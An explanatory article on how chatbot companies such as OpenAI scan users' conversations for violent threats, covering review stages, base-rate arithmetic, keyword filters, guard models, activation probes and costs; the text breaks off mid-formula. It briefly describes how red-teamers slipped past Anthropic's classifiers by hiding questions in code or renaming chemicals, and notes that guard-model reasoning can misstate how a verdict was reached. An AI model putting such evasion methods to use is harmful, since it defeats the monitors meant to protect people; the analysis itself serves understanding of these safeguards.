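# Scanning private chatbot conversations for violent threats: language-model classifiers, keyword filters and false alarms

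## What scanning a chatbot conversation involves

Companies that run AI chatbots check users' conversations for signs that somebody means to do harm. When a user sends a message to a chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, the company's servers store it with the reply, and software there scans it. If the software finds something suspicious, it raises a flag, an automated mark that sends the conversation or the account for further checking. A member of staff may then read what the person wrote. Staff can dismiss the flag, ban the user or tell the police. When a company goes to the police without a government request, this is called a referral. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals between July and September 2026, according to Rijo's *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026).

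Anyone who reads a threat on a public forum can report it. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists such user reports alongside automated detection, but usually no other person reads a private chat, so in practice a threat there goes unnoticed unless the software finds it. The company also tends to know who the user is. OpenAI's *EU privacy policy* lists name, contact details, date of birth and payment information among the account data, so the company can quickly link flagged text to a named person.

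People tell chatbots things they would tell few others. OpenAI's chief executive stressed this in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (Altman, 2025), arguing that conversations with an AI deserve the kind of protection the law gives to talks with a doctor or a lawyer. He made exceptions in the same post: automated systems would monitor for serious misuse, and threats to someone's life or plans to harm others might go to human reviewers. In its policy on law-enforcement requests, OpenAI (2025) commits to giving police the content of chats only on a valid warrant or its equivalent, except in emergencies. In a referral, by contrast, the company itself decides that the police should know.

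A program may be excellent at recognising threatening text while its owner has very little idea which of the people who write it are dangerous. Whether anyone, with or without a machine, can tell which of them will act on their threats is a separate question.

### OpenAI's stages, from software to police

OpenAI first described the practice in three sentences of *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), a post mostly about users in distress. It wrote that August that when it detects users "who are planning to harm others", it routes their conversations to "specialized pipelines", where a small team trained on its usage policies reads them and can ban the account. If the reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, OpenAI might refer the case to the police. Saying that the company detects users who are planning harm slightly overstates what the software does.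 The software detects text, and the reviewers have to work out whether the person who wrote it is planning anything.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published on 28 April, gives a much fuller description. It begins with automated detection, which covers what users write and how they behave, and names classifiers, reasoning models, hash-matching and blocklists as the tools.

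A classifier is a model that reads text and gives it a score or a label for a category such as planned violence. The company picks a threshold, and the system flags any text that scores above it. Lowering the threshold catches more real cases but also flags more innocent text. A reasoning model is a language model that works through intermediate steps before it answers. It can read a written safety policy and judge whether a conversation violates it. A language model trained or instructed to do that job is called a guard model. OpenAI does not explain how it divides the work between its classifiers and its reasoning models.

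The other two tools are older and simpler. In hash-matching, software computes a short fingerprint of a file and looks for it in a list of fingerprints of known illegal material. This works well for an image that has circulated before but cannot detect a newly written threat. A blocklist is a list of forbidden words, phrases, web addresses or other items. It is the closest thing in OpenAI's inventory to a keyword filter, a program that flags text containing listed words or patterns. (Programmers often call such a search grep, after the Unix command.) Blocklists are thus still in use in 2026 alongside language models. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) gives only one example, a set of blocklists from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that fights child sexual abuse material online. The company does not say there whether it also searches chats for violent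 words. According to the same document, classifiers assess text, images and audio in real time.

Trained staff then review the exchange the software flagged, the conversation around it and any pattern in the user's behaviour over time. OpenAI says this step is needed because automated systems may pick up a worrying signal "without fully capturing intent or nuance". The reviewers can dismiss the flag or give it low priority, find a breach of the rules, or refer the case for closer review. If a breach warrants a ban, the company aims to cut off access immediately, and it may also close the user's other accounts and watch for new ones. Users can appeal.

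A limited number of cases get a deeper investigation, in which staff rate the overall risk against structured criteria and mental-health and behavioural experts help with the difficult ones. OpenAI notifies the police if the conversations point to an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", even if the user has not spelled out a target, a means and a time. This commitment is firmer and somewhat wider than the one in the August 2025 post, which said the company "may" refer an imminent threat to the police. Between the two posts, in February 2026, a person whose account OpenAI had banned months earlier without telling the police carried out the shooting at Tumbler Ridge in British Columbia.

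The stages form a cascade, in which the least demanding check covers every message and more demanding ones cover only what it flags. Investigators can't read every message, so software screens them first, and a conversation it doesn't flag will normally never reach a human. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that some material its classifiers should have blocked had got through, usually because a classifier had underestimated how severe it was, and said it was adjusting its thresholds. This concerned the filter on ChatGPT's own replies, but a classifier that reads users' messages can fail in the same way.

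It also matters how much text the software reads at once. A question about a building's opening hours is harmless by itself but more worrying three messages after a fantasy about shooting the people who work there. ChatGPT's training now takes account of this. OpenAI wrote in May 2026 that a request that looks ordinary alone may mean something very different beside earlier signs of harmful intent, and that the model should connect such signals "without overreacting in ordinary conversations". That work concerns how the chatbot answers, but the same difficulty applies to the separate system that decides what happens to the user's account. A flag may therefore concern one message, one conversation or months of use.

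The most recent addition will let ChatGPT end a conversation automatically when someone seems to be fixating on violence or on seriously harming another person. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced the change on 30 October 2026 and planned to start rolling it out within weeks. After several such endings, OpenAI may temporarily pause the account. The change allows software alone to impose a small penalty, whereas in earlier descriptions a reviewer looked at the flag before any consequence followed.

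### Self-harm takes a different route

In August 2025 OpenAI said that it was "currently not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement", out of respect for privacy. Three weeks later it announced an exception for minors. Altman wrote that if a user under 18 had suicidal thoughts, the company would try to reach the parents and, if it could not, would contact the authorities in case of imminent harm.

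For adults, the rule appears to stand, judging from OpenAI's later descriptions. The police step of April 2026 applies to harm to others. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature for adults that the company added in May. The user nominates a friend or relative in advance. Software looks for talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, and a small team reviews what it finds, aiming to finish in under an hour. The nominated person may then get a short message with no transcript. The post describes no police step. In August a company spokesperson gave much the same account, saying that ChatGPT alerts the contact if the user has listed one, according to NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), a follow-up published in September. Many users will not have listed one. The app had not notified the reporter, her editor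 or several other users about the feature, nor a colleague who opened a new account.

The word "currently" in the 2025 statement leaves room for change, and in its help page *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, OpenAI reserves a general right to share information connected with the feature with authorities where the law requires it or safety makes it necessary. OpenAI also promises there that ChatGPT will tell users when a conversation is going to human review under this feature, and that no reviewer will see the conversation if no such notice appears. The April description of the violence route contains no equivalent promise.

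### Four outcomes and three rates

Checking a conversation for threats has four possible results. A true positive is a conversation with a genuine threat that the system flags, and a false negative is one that it misses. A false positive is an innocent conversation that the system flags, and a true negative is one that it leaves alone. The table shows how many of each there might be in 1,000 conversations, ten of which contain a genuine threat. The numbers are invented, and ten in a thousand is far more than any company is likely to see.

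| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine threat | 8 (true positives) | 2 (false negatives) | 10 |
| No threat | 40 (false positives) | 950 (true negatives) | 990 |
| Total | 48 | 952 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of real cases that the system flags (8 out of 10, or 80%). The false-positive rate is the share of innocent cases that it flags (40 out of 990, or about 4%). Precision is the share of flags that are correct (8 out of 48, or about 17%).

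This system leaves 96% of innocent conversations alone, but five out of six of its flags are wrong. Both figures reflect the same 40 wrongly flagged conversations. They are a small share of the many innocent conversations, which gives a false-positive rate of 4%, but they make up most of the few flags, so precision, the share of flags that are correct, is low. A company that wants to reassure its users will naturally quote the 4%. A reviewer working through the queue, or a police officer deciding how seriously to take a report, needs the precision. Precision depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all conversations that truly belong to the category, here 1%.

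Accuracy, the share of all conversations that the system sorts correctly, is misleading here. It is 95.8% in the table, but a program that never flagged anything would score 99%.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. With a stricter setting, the same system might flag only ten innocent conversations but catch only five of the ten threats. Precision would double to 33%.

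Human review has a similar effect at a later stage. Suppose staff read the 48 flagged conversations, rightly dismiss 36 of the 40 innocent ones and wrongly dismiss two of the eight threats. Ten conversations remain, six of them genuine threats, so precision rises from 17% to 60%. Sensitivity across the whole process falls from 80% to 60%, and reviewers cannot recover the two threats the software missed, because those never entered the queue. Error figures therefore need to be reported with the stage they describe, since the precision of raw flags and the precision of referrals can differ enormously within one company.

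### Three meanings of "false positive"

The table depends on someone knowing which ten conversations are genuine. In practice, people use "false positive" for at least three situations.

In the simplest kind of false alarm, the text was not a threat. A novelist drafts a killer's monologue, a student asks about a historical massacre, or two friends have a running joke about murdering their landlord. OpenAI notes that people talk about violence in fictional, historical, political and personal ways. A careful reader who sees enough of the conversation can usually tell whether such text is a threat, though a user who disguises a real plan as a short story will fool some readers.

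Some false alarms come from people who are angry but have no plan to act. A man who has just lost his job writes that he is going to kill his manager, means it for about an hour, and does nothing. The software is right to flag the wording as a threat, and a reviewer who sees only the words might well flag it too. Someone could recognize the false alarm only by knowing the man's state of mind, which the transcript shows only in part.

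The hardest case is a person who writes a plan for violence but would never have carried it out. He names a date and a weapon and looks up the route, then stays at home when the day comes. Neither the text nor his state of mind when he wrote it necessarily reveals that he won't act, which could become clear only after the date has passed.

Precision can change severalfold depending on what counts as a correct flag. In the earlier example, eight of the 48 flags were "genuine". If those eight texts really do threaten someone, three of their writers have a plan, and one of those three would go through with it, then the same 48 flags give a precision of 17% for finding threatening text, 6% for finding plans and 2% for finding future attackers.

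OpenAI's process uses more than one of these standards. OpenAI says its reviewers ask whether the flagged activity breaks the company's policies "and/or indicates that a user may carry out an act of violence". The text alone can justify a ban, since threatening someone breaks the rules whatever the writer intends, but a referral to the police depends on a forecast of what the user will do. For the man who lost his job, a ban might be correct under the policy and a call to the police a mistake, and a single "false-positive rate" covering both decisions would hide the difference. What counts as a false negative also depends on the standard. If the aim is to find future attackers, the misses include everyone who attacks without having typed a threatening word to a chatbot, and no human or machine could have identified them by reading the text.

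Acting on a forecast also removes the chance to see whether it was right. Once the police have visited a man and taken his gun, nobody will learn whether he would have used it. In its October 2026 announcement, quoted by Rijo, OpenAI says its referrals are "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots". In some cases investigators may find good evidence of a plot, such as a purchased weapon or a message to an accomplice. If they have only the chat and no attack follows, they can't tell whether one was prevented or the threat was empty.

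## How keyword filters and language-model classifiers decide, and what they cost to run

The software that first flags a message can search it for particular words or run it through a language model trained to tell threats from other writing, and the two methods make different kinds of mistakes.

### Keyword filters

A keyword filter is a program that checks each message against a hand-written list of worrying words, such as "kill", "shoot" and "bomb". In the simplest version, a single match flags the message.

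A keyword filter that looks for the letters "kill" anywhere will also match "skill", while one that accepts only the whole word will miss "killing". Programmers handle this with patterns. *The Angry Echo Chamber*, which tracks the language of online "incel" (involuntary celibate) communities, uses a list of sadness words that includes "disappoint*", where the asterisk stands for any ending. Another solution is stemming, in which the program reduces every word in the list and the message to its stem, then compares the stems.

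A serious word list takes a lot of work to build. For *The Grievance Dictionary* (2021), a word list for assessing written threats, van der Vegt, Mozes and colleagues first asked 21 threat-assessment specialists what they look for when they judge whether the writer of a text will act on it. They sorted the answers into 79 categories and kept the 22 that a word list could plausibly capture, including violence, weaponry, planning, deadlines and loneliness. They dropped "mentioning target" because the words would differ in every case. That omission matters because a named target is one of the first things a human reader would look for.

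Thirteen doctoral students then supplied 1,951 starting words. The researchers expanded the list to 24,322 words by adding synonyms and words that tend to occur in similar contexts, such as "dagger" and "machete" for "knife". More than 2,300 people recruited online rated each word from 0 to 10 for how well it fitted its category. The version the researchers tested keeps only the 3,643 words with an average rating of 7 or more.

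The program scores a text by calculating the percentage of its words that fall into each category. An alternative version weights each match by its average rating, so "bloodshed" can count for more than a word that only loosely suggests violence. Whoever runs the filter then has to add a rule for flagging messages, such as sending a message to a reviewer if more than 3% of its words concern violence, or if a weapon and a violent verb occur in the same sentence. The researchers recommend using the dictionary on texts of at least 25 words, but many chat messages are shorter.

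Simple matching is very fast. A single processor core could check a day's worth of ChatGPT conversations in about 11 hours, assuming that the program checks 500 megabytes a second and that ChatGPT and its users produce five billion exchanges a day of 4,000 characters each, or 20 terabytes of text. The cost calculation below explains the figure of five billion.

A keyword filter is also easy to inspect, because anyone with the word list can see which word caused a flag and argue about whether it belongs there. Van der Vegt and colleagues published their list partly because errors in threat assessment have such serious consequences, and they complain that many similar tools use secret lists. But people who know what is on a list can avoid the words on it. The researchers note that some fringe communities already change their vocabulary to get past moderation on social media.

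The main weakness of keyword filters is that a match shows only that a word occurs, not who is doing what to whom, or whether anyone is doing anything. In 680,792 ordinary blog and forum posts, about 18% of the words matched some category of the dictionary, which includes words such as "organize", "support" and "love". In the manifestos of lone-actor terrorists, 44% did. The dictionary was also tested on abusive messages to politicians and on essays in which the same participants wrote whatever came to mind. Words from the hate category made up 1.29% of the abusive messages and 1.83% of the essays, so a filter built on those words would have picked out the essays instead of the abuse. The abusive messages did contain more words about violence, murder and weapons, so the dictionary was still of some use.

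A keyword filter also misses threats made in ordinary words, because the filter has nothing to match. Multiple languages make this problem worse, because each needs its own list, including slang and idioms about killing people. More than half of ChatGPT's active users now write mainly in a language other than English, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026).

### Classifiers that learn from examples

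A classifier learns from examples instead of matching a list of words. Its developers collect thousands of texts, and people label each one as, say, threatening or harmless. Training then adjusts the numbers inside the model until its scores match the labels as closely as possible. To score a new message, the model breaks it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes them together to produce a number, usually between 0 and 1. Because the score depends on the whole passage, "kill" can raise it in one sentence and hardly affect it in another.

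OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that, with this method, the written safety policy guides the people who label the examples but is never part of the classifier's input. The model has to infer the rules from how texts with different labels differ. If the company changes its policy on violent fiction, for example, it needs new labels and has to retrain the classifier.

OpenAI offers one such classifier free to outside developers. OpenAI's *Moderation* suggests using the classifier's results to filter content, send a request for review or intervene with accounts that submit flagged content. According to *OpenAI Moderation*, a page of Mozilla.ai's developer documentation, the classifier covers 13 categories and its scores are calibrated. When scores are calibrated, about 80% of the texts that score 0.8 for a category belong to it.

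The category, however, describes a kind of text. OpenAI's *Moderations* defines "harassment/threatening" as harassment "that also includes violence or serious harm towards any target". A score of 0.8 therefore means that the message very probably fits that description, not that there is an 80% chance of an attack. Self-harm has a separate category for intent, but violence has only a general category and one for graphic content. OpenAI's internal classifiers for planned violence may use different categories.

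A classifier's accuracy depends on the examples used to train it. OpenAI's *omni moderation information for developers* reports that adding 69,000 synthetic examples raised an earlier version's score on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551, where 1 is perfect. But if every training text about making something is dangerous, the model may learn to react to the word "make". It would then work like a bad keyword filter, while costing more to run.

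### Guard models and written policies

Guard models take the policy as part of their input. One example is Qwen3Guard, a family of guard models from the Chinese company Alibaba. According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the generative version receives a prompt containing the task, the safety categories, the conversation and the required answer format, then writes a verdict and a category. Software must then find the verdict in that text. *SalamahBench* (2026), an evaluation of safety in Arabic language models, does this with regular expressions, the pattern-matching technique that keyword filters also use.

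The Qwen Team trained Qwen3Guard on more than 1.19 million samples. To stop the model relying on surface words, the team wrote pairs of similar sentences with opposite labels, such as a request for instructions to make a bomb and one for instructions to make a cake. It also added a third label, "controversial", between "safe" and "unsafe". To find controversial texts, the team trained a strict model and a lenient one and selected the texts on which they disagreed. A company using Qwen3Guard can decide whether to treat controversial texts as safe or unsafe.

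Qwen3Guard's "Violent" category covers instructions for committing violence and also "depictions of violence", so it could include a murder scene in a novel. Threats fall under "Unethical Acts", along with insults, discrimination and other things. A company using either category to find people planning attacks would also flag unrelated text. The model is meant to catch harmful requests and replies, so anyone looking for planned violence has to write a policy for that purpose.

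OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, accepts any policy its operator supplies. It comes in two sizes, both of which anyone can download. The model receives the policy and the conversation together, writes out its reasoning about how the policy applies, and then gives a verdict. For a threat, the reasoning might be that the user names a real colleague, that the conversation contains no sign of fiction, and that the policy's clause on threats applies. Operators can change the policy without retraining the model.

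OpenAI developed the method for an internal tool, Safety Reasoner. The company trained the tool on cases that human experts had already judged, rewarding it for reaching the same judgments. When OpenAI launches a new product, it often starts with a strict policy, uses a lot of computing power for checking, and adjusts the policy as it learns more about the risks. In some recent launches, safety reasoning took up as much as 16% of total computing power.

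The model's reasoning gives a reviewer something to check, but it isn't always a reliable account of how the model decided. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) warns that the reasoning can contain invented material, including language that doesn't reflect the policy being applied. OpenAI also found that a dedicated classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform the reasoning model.

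Writing out the reasoning is also slow. According to *LPG* (2026), a guard model with a long policy has to find the clause that applies, but a long written deliberation about every message is impractical. Several groups have responded by training models to reason in their internal numbers instead of in words. *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (Sai, Wen and Chen, 2026) reports a guard model that matches one with written reasoning while running 12.9 times as fast and using 22.4 times fewer tokens.

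The drawback is that a reviewer has no explanation to read. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) offers a partial solution. Its model internally considers a harmless and a harmful interpretation of each message, and can write out an explanation afterwards on request. It ran 19.4 times as fast as the reasoning model it learned from. A company could produce explanations only for the few conversations that reach its staff. These explanations closely resemble what the slower model would have written, but that doesn't prove they describe what led to the verdict.

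### Probes inside the chatbot

All the methods so far process the conversation separately from the chatbot. A probe saves most of that work. When a chatbot answers a message, it turns every token into long lists of numbers, its activations, which carry information about what the text means. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as its input. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1:

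p = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is the list of activations, w the list of weights, b a constant, and σ a function that converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The chatbot has to compute x anyway, so the probe adds only the multiplication and the sum. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues estimate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate small classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

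Cunningham and colleagues work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbots, and their system blocks requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their results show how probes work and how much they save, but not how well a probe would find threats against people.

A probe that scores each token separately can give a high score because of a single word, much as a keyword filter does. To prevent this, the Anthropic team averaged the scores over 16 neighbouring tokens during training, so that only a sustained run of suspicious text produced a high result. But averaging over too much text can hide a short harmful passage. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested probes on requests for help with cyberattacks, some of them hidden in very long prompts full of harmless computer code. A linear probe that averaged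 over the whole prompt missed 99% of the hidden requests. One probe that relied on the highest-scoring tokens caught all of them but also flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts. For further experiments, the researchers chose a design that averages over short windows and takes the highest result. It missed 3% and wrongly flagged about 1%.

The same problem would arise with a one-sentence threat in a very long chat about something else, but the exact percentages for cyberattacks can't be assumed to apply to violence.

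Kramár and colleagues also set their threshold according to which mistakes they considered worse. When they tuned their probes, they counted wrongly flagging ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missing an attack. Wrongly flagging a harmless question that resembled an attack, such as one about how a famous data breach happened, counted less than half as much as a miss. They considered an occasional false alarm of that sort acceptable. If a system for detecting violent threats used similar weights, it would wrongly flag historians, crime writers and worried relatives more often than other users, because its designers had chosen to tolerate those errors.

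Google now uses probes in Gemini to detect misuse for cyberattacks. A probe works only with the model it was trained on, and only a company with access to that model's activations can use it. To check old conversations with a new probe, the company would have to run the stored text through the model again.

### Six messages through both methods

The invented messages below illustrate the differences between a keyword filter that flags any form of "kill", "murder", "shoot", "stab", "gun" or "bomb" and a language model instructed to flag text in which the user seems to threaten or plan violence against a real person. The filter's results follow from its list, while the language model's results are a judgment of what a good model would probably do.

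| Message | Keyword filter | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| "Mum is going to kill me when she sees the phone bill." | Flag ("kill") | No flag. This is a common idiom. |
| "Write the next scene. Marek sits in the car with the gun on his lap and decides to shoot the judge." | Flag ("gun", "shoot") | Probably no flag, since the user is asking for fiction. |
| "Why did Gavrilo Princip shoot Archduke Franz Ferdinand?" | Flag ("shoot") | No flag. |
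| "My brother sold Dad's car behind our backs. I'm going to kill him, and I mean it this time." | Flag ("kill") | Probably a flag. The words threaten a real person. |
| "After Friday nobody in that office will laugh at me again. I've written the letters and found a home for the dog." | No flag | Probably a flag, though the danger may be suicide. |
| Three chats over two weeks: "The council ruined my life and they'll be sorry." "Which evening does the council meet?" "Can I write a will without a lawyer?" | No flag | Probably no flag for any chat alone, and possibly one for all three together. |

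The filter flags the four messages that contain a violent word and misses the two that would worry a careful reader most. A better pattern would flag only "I" followed closely by a violent verb and then "him", "her" or "them". This would clear the idiom, the thriller and the history question and still catch the angry brother. No pattern that relies on violent words will find the last two messages, because they don't contain any.

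These examples favor the language model over the keyword filter. Both would flag "I'm going to shoot my boss". The language model's results also depend on its instructions. If it were given Qwen3Guard's "Violent" category instead of the policy used here, it might well flag the thriller.

Even where the language model does better than the keyword filter, it judges the text and not the writer's intent. The message about the dog could come from someone who is planning an attack, is thinking of suicide, or has resigned and is moving abroad. A more capable model could list these possibilities and perhaps rank them sensibly, but it couldn't determine from two sentences which one is true.

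### Context across messages and chats

The council example depends on how much text the model processes at once. Processing too little can cause errors even within a single exchange. Anthropic's earlier classifiers checked users' messages and the chatbot's replies separately, and testers found ways to make each look innocent. They scattered a forbidden question through computer code, or had the chatbot replace the names of chemicals with harmless ones. When Cunningham and colleagues switched to a classifier that processes the message and the reply together, serious successful attacks fell from about 19 to about 9 per million attempts.

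Separate chats are harder to handle, because running months of conversation through a model for every routine question would be impractical. In May 2026, OpenAI described its solution, the safety summary, in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*. A safety summary is a short factual note about something in an earlier conversation that may matter in a rare, high-risk situation. A model trained for safety reasoning writes the note, and OpenAI keeps it for a limited time. ChatGPT can draw on it later if it is relevant to a serious safety concern. Mental-health experts helped decide when to create a note, how much of the past to take into account and for how long.

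In the example, a note on the first chat might record that the user said council staff would be sorry. If the user later asked when the council meets, ChatGPT could respond more carefully, perhaps by asking what was going on.

OpenAI tested the changes on conversations written to resemble high-risk cases and counted how often ChatGPT gave the intended safe response. In long single conversations, that rate improved by 16% for harm to others and by 50% for suicide and self-harm. Across several conversations, with GPT-5.5 Instant as the chatbot, it improved by 52% for harm to others and by 39% for suicide and self-harm. OpenAI also rated the notes more than 4,000 times, and they scored 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. In everyday chats, users showed no meaningful preference between answers with and without the notes.

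These figures measure ChatGPT's replies, not how accurately OpenAI flags accounts. A chatbot that is a little too cautious with an innocent user does little harm, but the same suspicion in an account review could lead to a ban. OpenAI also doesn't give the starting rates, so an improvement of 52% could mean a rise from 40% to 61% of test conversations, or from 60% to 91%.

The post describes the notes as an aid to ChatGPT's answers and doesn't mention account reviews. If OpenAI did use them in account reviews, the gap between the two scores would matter, because a note can be about the right subject and still get a detail wrong. For instance, it might leave out that the user was quoting someone else, and a reviewer who had only the note wouldn't notice the omission.

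### What it costs to read everything

Public figures allow a rough estimate of what it would cost to put every ChatGPT message through a language model. Users sent 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, according to the United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, a summary of an analysis from Harvard, Duke and OpenAI. ChatGPT had just over 700 million weekly users at the time. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) reports that the company had passed 1 billion by the end of July 2026. Growth in users alone would bring the daily total to about 3.6 billion messages. People also send more messages as they get used to ChatGPT, with 50% more a day after six months than when they signed up. The calculation below assumes 5 billion messages a day, which could easily be off by a billion or two.

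It also assumes that a message and its reply total 1,000 tokens (about 750 English words), the safety policy adds another 1,000, and the model outputs a ten-token verdict.

The cheapest text model on OpenAI's current list is gpt-6-luna. OpenAI says in *GPT-5.6 Luna* that it designed the previous Luna model for cost-sensitive, high-volume work, which describes scanning well. According to OpenAI's *Flagship models*, gpt-6-luna costs $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. Cached input, which the system has recently processed and stored, costs $0.01 per million tokens. The policy qualifies for the cached price because it is the same every time.

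Five billion exchanges a day, at 1,000 tokens each, make 5 trillion tokens, which cost $500,000. The policy adds $50,000 and the verdicts $25,000. The total is $575,000 a day, or about $210 million a year, which is roughly a hundredth of a cent per message.

If the model writes 300 tokens of reasoning before each verdict (another assumption), the output costs $775,000 a day and the yearly bill rises to about $484 million. This expense explains the interest in models that reason without writing out their reasoning. Another model's prices give a cross-check. xpay's *Groq Pricing* (2026) lists what Groq, a company that runs AI models for others, charged in May for the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model: $0.075 for input and $0.30 for output. With the same 300 tokens of reasoning and no discount for the policy, that model would cost $1.2 million a day, close to the $1.3 million for gpt-6-luna.

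A language model costs more to run if it rereads the whole conversation each time the user writes something. After 20 exchanges it has processed 210,000 tokens, compared with 20,000 if it had read each exchange only once. Most of those tokens are repeats that qualify for the cached price, so the bill roughly doubles. Without that price, it would grow about tenfold.

A cascade reduces the running cost much further. In Anthropic's first cascade, a small classifier checked all the traffic and passed about 10% to one that was three times as expensive to run. The small classifier still accounted for 77% of the total cost because it processed everything. Cunningham and colleagues then replaced it with a probe, which costs almost nothing to run and passed on about 5.5% of traffic. The new system needed about a fortieth of the computing power of a single classifier checking all traffic. Anthropic's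 original classifiers had added 23.7% to the cost of running the chatbot, according to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025).

Google's cascade uses the probe slightly differently. It clears messages with very low scores, flags those with very high scores, and leaves the rest to a language model, which handled about 8% of requests. The combination made slightly fewer errors than the language model alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. The error bars were wide, so the saving is more certain than the gain in accuracy. For possible police referrals, Anthropic's arrangement seems safer, because the messages with the highest scores are the ones that need a second check.

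The table applies Anthropic's 5.5% to the ChatGPT estimate and treats the probe as free. The 5.5% comes from a system for a different danger, so using it here is an assumption. The table also includes gpt-6-astra, which costs 100 times as much per token as gpt-6-luna.

| Model | Every message | Only the 5.5% that a probe passes on |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-luna, verdict only | $210 million a year | $12 million a year |
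| gpt-6-luna with written reasoning | $484 million a year | $27 million a year |
| gpt-6-astra, verdict only | $21 billion a year | $1.2 billion a year |

OpenAI's real costs are presumably lower than the prices it charges customers. Scanning for threats can also run in the background, because nobody is waiting for the result. OpenAI already runs Safety Reasoner this way in some cases, and its price list also has a set of prices at half the rates used here.

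All these cost estimates will soon be out of date. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reported on 30 July that the price of GPT-5.6 Luna had fallen by about 80%, to $0.20 per million input tokens. Its successor, gpt-6-luna, costs half that. Before the July cut, processing the same text would have cost roughly ten times as much as it does now.

A large company can afford to run a cheap language model on every message, so cost is no longer a good reason to rely on keyword filters alone. Human reviewers' time is a much tighter limit. Anthropic's finished system flagged only 0.05% of traffic, but at 5 billion messages a day, that rate would produce 2.5 million flags daily, most of them false alarms if real threats are rare.

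### What scanning cannot reach

A company can scan only the conversations that pass through its own servers. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it at home, because its developer has published its parameters, the numbers that make it work. TechInformed reports that the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model fits on a graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory, which many gaming computers have. OpenAI built it from an open-weight chat model with the same number of parameters. People who run such a model on their own computers needn't send their conversations through OpenAI or anyone else, and they can remove any filter that came with the software.

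A chatbot company also doesn't normally have access to what its users tell a rival. Somebody could vent to one chatbot, ask a second about opening hours and get help with a will from a third. Each company would then hold one piece of the council example, and even the best classifier would find very little in any of them. The same gap helps a person who has lost an account and moves to another company's chatbot, because the new company has none of the earlier conversations.

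## Why rare events produce many false alarms

Software that wrongly flags only one innocent user in a thousand would flag about a million innocent people among a billion users. If 1,000 of those users were planning an attack and the software caught them all, nearly all the flags would still be wrong.

People who hear that a test is 99% accurate tend to conclude that a positive result is 99% likely to be right, without asking how rare the condition is. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026), a paper on datasets that researchers assemble with automatic detectors, calls this the base-rate fallacy and cites Bar-Hillel's 1980 work on it.

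### The formula

Let N be the number of users, p the base rate, s the sensitivity and f the false-positive rate. There are N·p real cases, and the system flags s·N·p of them. There are N·(1 − p) innocent users, and it flags f·N·(1 − p) of those. Dividing the correct flags by all flags gives the precision. N cancels out, which leaves:

precision = s·p / (s·p + f·(1 − p))

This is a form of Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability in the light of new evidence. It is often easier to use with odds:

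precision / (1 − precision) = [p / (1 − p)] × [s / f]

The first bracket is the odds that a user is a real case before any scanning. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the system is to flag a real case than an innocent user. A flag multiplies the odds by that ratio. If the odds start at one to a million and the ratio is 900, they rise to 900 to a million, or roughly one to 1,100.

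The ratio can be low even for a capable language model. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested tools that check the citations in scientific papers. If 2% of citations were bad, about 24 of every 25 that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 flagged would be false alarms. By the odds formula, this means GPT-5.1 was only about twice as likely to flag a bad citation as a good one. GPT-5.1 is now an old model, and checking citations is a different task from detecting threats, but the same arithmetic applies to any detector.

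A fall in the base rate can also cancel out a large technical improvement. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) describes a hypothetical defence that stops 90% of attacks and wrongly interferes with 1% of honest interactions. If one interaction in 100 is an attack, 47.6% of its interventions are correct. If one in 1,000 is an attack, the same calculation puts the share at about 8%. Developers would have to cut the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% to bring it back to about 47%.

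### A billion users and 1,000 planners

In this illustrative example, a billion people use a chatbot in a week, 1,000 of them are planning an attack, and the software flags 900 of those 1,000. Staff then review every flag. They keep 80% of the real cases, which leaves 720, and clear 99% of the false flags.

| False-positive rate | Innocent users flagged | Precision of flags | Innocent users left after review | Precision after review |
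|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 million | 0.002% | 500,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 1 million | 0.09% | 10,000 | 7% |
| 0.001% | 10,000 | 8% | 100 | 88% |

Review greatly improves precision, but reviewers also dismiss 180 real planners, on top of the 100 that the software missed. At five minutes a flag and 40 hours a week, reviewing a million flags would occupy about 2,100 full-time staff for a week, while reviewing 10,000 would occupy about 21.

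For half of all flags to be right, the number of false flags has to equal the number of correct ones, so f·(1 − p) = s·p. That gives:

f = s·p / (1 − p) ≈ 0.9 × 0.000001 = 0.0000009

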